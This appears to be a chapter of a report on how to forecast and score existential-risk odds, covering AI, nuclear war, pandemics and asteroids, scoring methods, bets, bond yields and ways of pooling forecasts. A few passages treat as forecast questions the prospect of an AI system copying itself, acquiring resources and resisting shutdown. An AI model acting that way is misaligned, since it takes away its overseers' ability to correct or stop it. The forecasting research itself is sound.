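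There is better evidence for the method than for the ranking. For the superforecasters, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Several questions together can be much more informative than one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four leading events. Their average odds of extinction were 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The public can also answer the four most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

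### Could one question settle the argument?

The institute had also asked people on opposite sides to look for such questions together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the project with 22 people that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other 11 were experts worried about AI. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe.

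The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median odds rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small change had nothing to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their odds, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

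Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions and tested 33. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

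Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%, so most sceptics had to expect small changes. And if both sides give an event the same probability, they should expect the gap between their estimates to be as wide, on average, after they learn whether it happened as it was before. They nearly agreed on one very important event. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

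The two sides could also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI system resists shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality that meets the criteria. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own members would have changed their minds by 2030. That may be sensible, since people they trust would presumably have seen new evidence, but the question leaves that evidence unspecified.

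The 2026 survey suggests that the speed of AI progress matters more than most of the questions in the 2023 project. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, learning which was true would resolve only about 7% of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens.

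### Small disasters as a guide to large ones

A forecaster can look at smaller disasters of the same kind and work out how quickly they become rarer as they get larger, instead of asking experts what an event would mean.

Inferring the odds of a catastrophe from smaller events works best for asteroids. A rock about 20 metres across, like the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, arrives every few decades, while one about 10 kilometres across, like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, arrives roughly every 100 million years. Astronomers can estimate the second rate without extrapolating from the first, by counting large asteroids with telescopes and comparing the count with craters on the Moon. They have found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide.

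In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the probability of an extinction-level impact at about 1 in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century, the same as Ord's figure.

For wars and pandemics, nobody can count the large ones in advance. Forecasters often assume a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Suppose a pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity comes once a century on average. Killing everyone would be two tenfold steps further, and the answer depends almost entirely on the factor:

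| Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a pandemic rarer by a factor of | Chance per century of one that kills everyone |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 11% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to derive limits on the risk of natural extinction. The odds in the first two rows exceed even the looser limit, about 0.7% a century, so they are hard to believe for natural diseases unless modern life has made pandemics much more dangerous. Neither the survival record nor the power law is much help in estimating the risk from a pathogen that someone designs to be worse than natural ones.

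Wars become rarer more slowly as they get larger. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a power law to the larger wars among 95 fought between states from 1823 to 2003, and found that a tenfold increase in battle deaths made a war only about 3.4 times rarer. If that pattern continues, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, or roughly a 5% chance per century, though the deadliest war in the data had fewer than 20 million.

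One objection is Pinker's argument that war has declined for lasting reasons, which would make the 5% too high. Clauset replied that the relative peace since 1945 could be luck, and would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics could show otherwise. A stronger objection is that the method of killing has changed. The armies in the data took years to kill millions of people, while nuclear weapons could do it in a day, which would make the extrapolation too low. But fear of nuclear weapons may also prevent wars that would once have happened, which would make it too high. We can't tell from the old wars which effect is larger.

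### Near misses

Forecasters can also study disasters that almost happened. Hellman gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. But its tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. That July, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the first two steps from Concorde's own record and of the last two from fires on other aircraft.

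Hellman tried to do the same for nuclear war. In a course handout, Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the four steps of his 2008 calculation, which considered only crises over Cuba:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three cases in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of those three cases |
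| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Implied by his final range |
| All four | 0.02–0.5% a year | Product |

On a page hosted by the American Physical Society, Hellman compares the resulting risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. Over a century, the risk comes to between 2% and 39%. He calls his estimate a lower bound, since a nuclear war could start in many other places.

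The first two steps amount to a single observation, because three cases in 50 years multiplied by one in three is one crisis in 50 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, one crisis in 50 years is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

The probability for the third step is a judgement about how likely war seemed to people in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%. Using Bundy's figure for this step would lower the century odds to between 0.2% and 1%.

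Hellman had good reason to discount Bundy's 1%, because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and many of them paid little attention to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Bundy's estimate was therefore based on incomplete information, but we can't infer the right number from that. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests about 25% for the torpedo incident, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. But the split between two officers doesn't establish a frequency, and the same incident could be evidence that crews restrain each other.

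That chapter puts the overall risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, half of Gross's figure. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk after the invasion to playing every year. With a six-chamber gun, those are risks of about 1.1% and 17% a year. Even the higher figure is hard to test, because it implies a 58% chance that the next three years would pass without a nuclear war, as they did.

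A longer list of nuclear close calls would add information only if someone could estimate how close each one came to war. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, quotes a Lancet commission that counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. If each had the same chance of causing a war, that chance was probably below 13%, since a higher one would have made 21 close calls without a war less than 5% likely. At 21 close calls in 62 years, this gives an upper limit of about 4.5% a year. But 62 years without a nuclear war give almost the same limit, even if the close calls are ignored. Doubling the list would halve the limit on the risk from each close call and leave the limit on annual risk about the same.

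Experts disagree enormously about nuclear risk. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

Critics draw different conclusions from this. In an online reply signed Peter and Josh, a nuclear expert argued that the history of nuclear war is too short to validate any model of the risk, and asked how such methods had performed on other rare events. Toton thinks deterrence has so many interacting parts that researchers should study it as a complex system. In *Reflections*, Scouras thinks no single method is sufficient and would combine what each offers. The expert's request for a track record seems the most useful, because people could act on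 it now.

Some forecasters have begun to build a record on the early steps. At an event described in the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, James Newport explained how his forecasting organisation, the Swift Centre, breaks a possible nuclear conflict into precursor events, as it did during tensions between India and Pakistan. Such forecasts could show who is good at predicting whether a border clash will become a war, but not who is right about whether a losing government would use a nuclear weapon.

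### Which dangers give useful warnings

Asteroids have the most informative precursors, because astronomers can see the dangerous objects years before they arrive. Natural pandemics come next. Outbreaks of many sizes are frequent, but the largest are too rare to establish how quickly frequency falls as size increases. Engineered pandemics have almost no record, but laboratory trials can test some of the steps involved in causing one. Nuclear crises are frequent enough to forecast and score, but none has led to a nuclear exchange, so there are no cases to show how likely that step is.

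Many events could precede an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about what they would mean for the odds. Those that would persuade sceptics tend to be disasters themselves. The event the superforecasters found most informative was one in which AI killed more than a million people, and they gave it only about a 6% chance of happening by 2050.

Ord's list also includes a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from unforeseen human-made dangers. Nobody can write intermediate questions about dangers that haven't been identified.

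## Scoring by other people's answers, bets and prices

Intermediate questions can test some of the steps towards a catastrophe, but an organiser who wants honest and careful forecasts for 2100 itself has to reward forecasters for something other than matching the outcome. The organiser can score forecasts against other people's answers, or use money that changes hands before then, in a private bet or in the bond market.

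### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person to predict another group's median forecast. The payment falls with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

A forecaster who cannot talk to the other group, but knows its members are good forecasters, should try to work out the right answer, because they will be trying to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

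Other answers can be Schelling points too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach her answer if they do it too, only the third equilibrium remains. The method therefore relies on recruiting people who are known to be careful.

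In June 2021, the researchers tested it on questions that would soon resolve. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. They promised $100 bonuses to the most accurate people in one randomly chosen group, to the people in a second group who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and to lottery winners in a third. The table gives each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

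| Group | Error in central forecasts | Error across five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Bonus for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Bonus for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the central forecasts, a bonus for matching the superforecasters worked as well as a bonus for accuracy. The second measure, which adds up the squared distances between the true value and each person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, slightly favoured the accuracy group. It is a poor measure, because people get their best expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The accuracy group gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which this measure rewards even if the ranges are too narrow.

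The bonus made people try harder, but it could not give them the superforecasters' knowledge. The superforecasters' median forecast for India was about 75,000 new cases, while the group paid to match them forecast 122,000, further away than the lottery group's 117,000. Participants also had a link to past data for every question, and no such data exists for human extinction.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. When Karger and colleagues argued for applying this method to existential risk, they also suggested scoring people on how well they predict which explanations others will judge insightful and which precautions most helpful.

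The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is a reason to prefer the lower odds if skill at predicting other forecasters indicates skill at predicting the world. People who do well on reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this is also true for long-range ones.

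The result could also come from how people guess the group's median. Suppose the median is 2%, and everyone guesses a number halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess about 1%, while someone who believes 20% will guess 11%. Neither has shown any insight into the risk, but the second person's error is about nine times as large in percentage points, because low estimates can't be far below a median that is already close to zero.

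The tournament's resolved questions are a better test of skill, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with the odds forecasters gave for 2100. One reader of the institute's announcement also noted that a few forecasters who had done unusually well in a separate annual contest gave higher odds of an AI catastrophe than the typical superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and probably biased. The link between predicting others' answers well and giving low odds is therefore weak evidence that the low odds are right.

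### Answers that are more common than people expect

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for reporting what they expect others to say, which may differ from what they believe. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, a 2004 paper by the psychologist Drazen Prelec, proposed a method for getting people to report their own beliefs. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted.

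Let *x* be the share of respondents who gave an answer, *y* one respondent's prediction of that share, and *ȳ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A respondent who chose answer *k* scores

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

where the sum covers all the possible answers *j*, and higher scores are better. The first term rewards the choice of answer. The second is zero for a perfect prediction of the shares and negative for any other. Prelec also allowed the organiser to give the second term less weight.

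Suppose an organiser asks many specialists whether they think the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. They all start out believing that either 60% or 20% of specialists would privately say yes, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. A specialist who thinks the answer is yes treats this opinion as evidence about the others. It raises the probability of the 60% figure to three-quarters, so this specialist predicts

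0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Someone whose private answer is no gives the 60% figure a probability of only one-third, and predicts that 33% will say yes.

If 60% do say yes, the geometric mean of the predictions for yes is about 42.5%. Yes is then more common than predicted and earns ln(0.60/0.425) ≈ 0.34, while no earns about −0.34. If only 20% say yes, the scores are −0.59 for yes and 0.24 for no. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, but each specialist can work out what to expect from each answer:

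| Private opinion | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of specialist do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect the others to. Prelec proved that this holds generally when there are enough respondents and they share a common prior. This means that they start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and come to differ only because each person's own opinion is evidence about that distribution. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior.

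The common prior is a strong assumption for catastrophe odds. A worried specialist who works among sceptics may expect fewer yes answers than a sceptic who works among worried people. The specialist would then expect yes to be less common than others predict, and could score higher by answering no.

Published surveys can remove the score's incentive to answer honestly. If everyone has read that 20% of specialists say yes, and predicts the same share again, neither answer will be surprisingly common and both will earn about zero.

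Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Frank and others in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. The method would help with catastrophe odds if specialists hid their real opinions to avoid looking foolish or alarmist, but those opinions could still be wrong.

### Peer prediction

The scoring method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) needs only one answer from each person. The three had in mind reviewers of products, academic papers or grant proposals, who may never have an objective result to check their reviews against.

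Paying reviewers to agree would not work. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer is satisfied with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A dissatisfied buyer should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so a reviewer paid to agree would hide the bad experience.

Under peer prediction, the organiser uses each report to calculate a probability for the next one, then scores that probability. If a buyer reports a bad experience, the organiser calculates a 54% chance that the next buyer will report a good one. If the buyer reports a good experience, the chance is 71%. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, a buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of 0.69 for reporting honestly and 0.75 for lying.

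Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that anyone who lies while everyone else is honest expects to do worse. The proof relies on a proper scoring rule, under which people expect the best score when the forecast being scored matches their true belief. If the next person is honest, their report is a real event that the organiser can forecast, and a buyer's honest report makes that forecast match what the buyer believes.

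But honesty is only one equilibrium, and in this example buyers earn more in another. If every buyer always reports a good experience, the organiser will forecast a 71% chance that the next report is good, and it always will be, for a score of 0.34. Honest buyers average a worse score, 0.63. Nobody can gain by being the only one to tell the truth, because reporting a bad experience would worsen that person's score from 0.34 to 0.62. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude to earn more.

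The organiser also needs to know how reports relate to each other. A shopping website can estimate this from millions of past reviews, but someone collecting opinions about human extinction would have to guess how often an expert finds a false argument convincing. An error in that guess could make lying the expert's best strategy.

### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market usually pays traders according to whether an event happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one that pays them according to the last forecast instead.

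Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the market's forecast towards the final one, and loses money for moving it away. If the forecast before yours was *p*, yours is *q* and the final one is *r*, your payment is proportional to

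r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the market gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and a forecaster raises it to 8%. If the final forecast is 10%, the forecaster gains about 0.018 under the formula. If it is 3%, the forecaster loses about 0.017.

The last forecaster has seen everyone's forecasts, so the final number should reflect more information than any earlier one. It is also hard to manipulate, because the effect of one misleading forecast should fade after enough others have added their own information. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if enough people forecast after a given forecaster, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that a forecaster who misreports while the others are honest expects to earn less.

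The design also makes it less attractive to agree without thinking. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and everyone earns zero. This is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than honest reporting, unlike the equilibrium in which every buyer praises the product.

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, share a common prior and each have evidence of their own. That evidence must be independent given the true answer, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Forecasts of extinction are unlikely to meet this condition, because many forecasters have seen each other's numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on real people, and considered doing so the most important next step.

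### Agreeing on the wrong answer

None of these methods can detect a mistake that everyone makes. Karger and colleagues' second study is a clear example. In August 2020, they recruited two teams of forecasters with excellent records to estimate how 13 possible policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The researchers paid each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median.

The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together, they expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

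The researchers took this agreement as evidence that the method gives stable estimates. But the teams had also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked:

| US deaths from Covid-19 | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | about 110,000 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

A forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths for 2020 would probably have earned less than one who said 280,000, because the target was the other team's median. Both teams used published epidemiological models and the same news, so they could easily make the same mistake without talking to each other.

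The policy estimates had no such check. Later research supported some of them, including the low ranking for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues pointed out that their version of the order was stricter than most American states' orders.

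Another objection is that forecasters may adjust their answers because they expect the other group to be biased. Karger and colleagues thought this unlikely if the other group had a strong record. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by an average of 15%.

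Someone with rare information may also ignore it because the other group won't know it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness and cheating, organisers can require written reasons, keep team membership secret and compare each forecaster with several groups.

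These measures can make forecasters more honest and better informed, but a strong record protects only against the kinds of shared mistakes that past questions would have exposed. The XPT's superforecasters had excellent records and still underestimated AI progress, as did the experts. A participant paid to match either group would have had an incentive to underestimate it too.

### A bet paid in advance

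Two people who disagree can bet without relying on anyone else's opinion. But in an ordinary bet on extinction, the pessimist can never collect. Rees and Pinker could make an ordinary bet because the disaster they bet on would have left nearly everyone alive.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend before any catastrophe. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

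To find the probability that makes the bet fair, let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world in those 13 years and *r* the real discount rate, which is how much more someone values money now than the same purchasing power a year later. The bet breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

so p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

| Real discount rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
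| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the probability is above the break-even figure for his discount rate, and Caplan should if he thinks it is below the figure for his. Someone who would otherwise borrow at a real interest rate of 6% should take Yudkowsky's side even if they think AI is perfectly safe, because the bet is a cheaper loan.

The two sides of a bet don't have to disagree. Suppose both people think there is a 10% chance that AI will end the world by 2030. One has savings that earn 2% after inflation, and the other has debts that cost 8%. Both gain if the saver pays the debtor now and is repaid in 2030 at a rate between the two, so we can't infer their views of AI from the bet.

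The lender also risks not being repaid, because someone who really expects the world to end in 2030 has little reason to save for the repayment. With $100 at stake, both men probably care more about their reputations than the money, but a bet large enough to change anyone's finances would need some form of security. The pessimist could not freely spend money locked up as security, which would defeat the purpose of paying early.

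These problems grow with the length of the bet. At a discount rate of 2%, someone who lent $100 for a century would want about $724 back if there were no risk of extinction. A 1% risk raises the fair repayment to about $732, and a one-in-six risk raises it to about $869. Raising the discount rate to just under 2.2% would have the same effect as adding the one-in-six risk. Nobody knows their own discount rate over a century that precisely, so even the terms of a perfectly enforceable bet could not show whether a lender accepted Ord's odds or was slightly more impatient.

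### What interest rates can reveal

Buying a long-term government bond is a version of Caplan's bet, because the buyer gives up money now in return for more later if there is still a government to pay it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this similarity in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) to ask what bond prices imply about AI.

They argue that two very different expectations should both raise interest rates. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, because an extra pound will be worth less to them later. In either case, borrowers have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

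r ≈ ρ + h + γg

Here *ρ* is ordinary impatience, *h* is the annual risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *g* is 2% and *γ* is 1, the rate is 3% before adding extinction risk.

Chow and colleagues used surveys and interest rates from 59 countries and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, whereas some earlier research had found little connection. In a January 2023 essay, they had argued that real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction from AI within the next 30 years.

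The formula also implies that bond markets are much better at detecting some beliefs than others. If everyone in the market adopted one of these beliefs, the real rate should rise by roughly this much:

| Belief | Rise in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.01 percentage points |
| Ord's one in six over a century, if all of it were extinction | 0.18 points |
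| A 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1.05 points |
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, with γ = 1 | 8 points |

Most published century odds would therefore have too small an effect on interest rates to detect. During 2022 the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 2.5 percentage points, more than ten times the effect of Ord's entire estimate, largely because the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing and ageing populations also move interest rates. Bond prices are better evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth soon than that they thought extinction unlikely.

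A high interest rate would be hard to interpret because optimism about growth and fear of extinction both push rates up. A low rate wouldn't rule out an expectation that AI will transform the economy, since workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more for the years without wages, which would push rates down.

The argument also works only if investors who understand AI can move the market. Someone who expects higher interest rates can bet against long-term bonds, but will profit only if other investors change their minds before it is too late. They can also borrow and spend the money before the catastrophe, but a few people with ordinary credit limits cannot do much to a market worth trillions of dollars. Even if bond prices did reflect what most investors believe, those investors could share a mistake, as the Covid-19 forecasters did.

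In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for more direct evidence by examining US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the standard model, such a fall means that investors expected less growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance had become less likely. It would be strange if better AI systems had persuaded investors of either, so other news may have moved yields in the same weeks, or the model may leave out something important, such as saving by workers who fear for their jobs.

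## Combining odds that differ a hundredfold

Someone who has to plan for a catastrophe usually wants one probability, but the published ones conflict. Standard formulas can combine them, but different formulas can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more on the same forecasts. The right formula depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### Making the numbers comparable

The forecasts have to be about the same event, with the same end date and conditions, such as whether governments take new action. Only four of the best-known estimates come close to this: the XPT's 1% and 6%, the Metaculus users' 5%, and the 2008 conference survey's 19%, all for extinction by 2100.

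It is tempting to rescue a short-term forecast by assuming a constant annual risk, but the forecaster may not believe that the risk is constant. The XPT asked the same groups about several end dates, so their answers can be compared with the converted figures:

| XPT median | Stated for 2030 | Extended to 2100 at constant risk | Stated for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.13% |
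| Global catastrophe from AI, experts | 0.35% | 3.4% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, experts | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3% |

Both groups thought most of the danger would come after 2030. Converting the superforecasters' 2030 figure for extinction into a century figure would have understated their actual estimate for the century almost 400-fold. The same conversion would overstate the estimate of someone who expects the danger to peak within ten years.

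### Three averages of the same five forecasts

Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% for the same event, end date and conditions. The arithmetic mean is 15.2%, and the median is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 50% becomes 1. Multiply the five odds and take the fifth root:

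(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

Converting back with 0.042/1.042 gives a probability of about 4.0%.

The three averages react very differently when one person changes their mind:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Lowest falls to 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Lowest falls to 0% | 15.2% | 5% | 0% |
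| Highest rises to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

The choice matters just as much with real forecasts. A useful geometric mean has to exclude the XPT participants who answered exactly zero. Among the remaining answers, converted to annual risks, the mean is about 12 times the geometric mean for extinction from all causes and 179 times for natural dangers other than disease.

Averaging the four published estimates of extinction by 2100 would hide this problem. Their mean is 7.8%, their median 5.5% and their geometric mean 5.0%. These averages are fairly close because each of the four estimates already summarizes a group's views, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals.

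### Why the forecasters disagree

The arithmetic mean is correct if one forecaster has the right model of the world and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%. Similarly, if each of the five forecasters is equally likely to have the right model, the chance of catastrophe is 15.2%. Reducing the lowest forecast a thousandfold would barely change this result, because there is still a four-in-five chance that someone else is right.

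The mean also keeps probabilities consistent with each other, as the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that nuclear war will end humanity and 1% that a pandemic will, while another gives 1% and 10%. Only one of these can happen, so both experts put the total at 11%. The geometric mean gives 3.2% for each danger, or about 6.5% in total, which neither expert believes. A commenter suggested rescaling the results so they add up. The essay's author replied that the pooled chance of one event would then depend on which other events the experts had been asked about.

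Supporters of the geometric mean have a consistency argument of their own. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that they agree is three times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each should triple their odds, which triples the geometric mean of the odds and raises the pooled probability from 4.0% to 11.2%, whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 27%, while pooling first gives 35%.

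This is a smaller problem for the mean than it looks. If only one of the five models is right, the new evidence should also change each model's weight, because the worried forecasters thought that evidence more likely to appear. With the weights adjusted, the mean is 35% in either order. The median also gives the same answer in either order, since tripling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle.

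The median's main advantage is that one strange answer can't move it far, but it ignores how far away the other answers are. It would still be 5% whether the two highest forecasts were 6% and 7% or 98% and 99%.

You can't tell which rule to use from the numbers alone. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter replied with the same numbers in a different case, where ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. Here the mean is far better than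 the median, though still too low.

The geometric mean does slightly better on short-term questions. Its average Brier score on 899 resolved Metaculus questions was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). These questions cover politics, science and technology, where most forecasters know roughly the same facts and extremely low answers often reflect real information.

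With century odds, though, the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% may reflect only how someone likes to write "very unlikely", yet the geometric mean treats it as strong evidence. People's estimates of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when researchers changed the format of the question. Forecasters also seem to disagree more about how the world works than about facts they could look up, which makes the arithmetic mean's assumption more plausible.

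But one careless high answer can largely determine the mean. Here, the person who said 50% contributes 10 of its 15.2 percentage points. Someone who has to choose one rule for a decision should probably still use the mean, after checking that the people who gave the highest odds had reasons for them.

When forecasts are close together, choosing the wrong rule for combining them often makes little difference to the score. In a simulation by Tammet and colleagues where the mean was correct, using the geometric mean instead worsened the average logarithmic score by only about 0.001. If the mean were correct for the five forecasts here, using the geometric mean would worsen the expected score by about 0.1.

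The result also depends on which quantity is averaged. One commenter on the essay advised averaging whatever quantity the decision depends on. A planner might want to know how long humanity can expect to last. Annual extinction risks of 0.1% and 2% imply average waits of 1,000 and 50 years, and the mean of those is 525 years. Averaging the risks first gives 1.05% a year, which implies a wait of only about 95 years.

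### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Forecasting researchers often extremise a pooled forecast, which means pushing it further from 50%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more extreme than any individual forecast when each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50% for an event, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their forecast to 25%. Each expert's evidence counts 3 to 1 against the event. Together, the evidence counts 9 to 1 against it, so the combined forecast should be 10%, lower than either expert's own.

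There is good evidence that extremising helps on short-term questions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that it has generally improved the average forecast, although teams of superforecasters often need little or none. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that close collaborators have already shared what they know, so their average reflects most of it, while people with very different sources have much more to combine.

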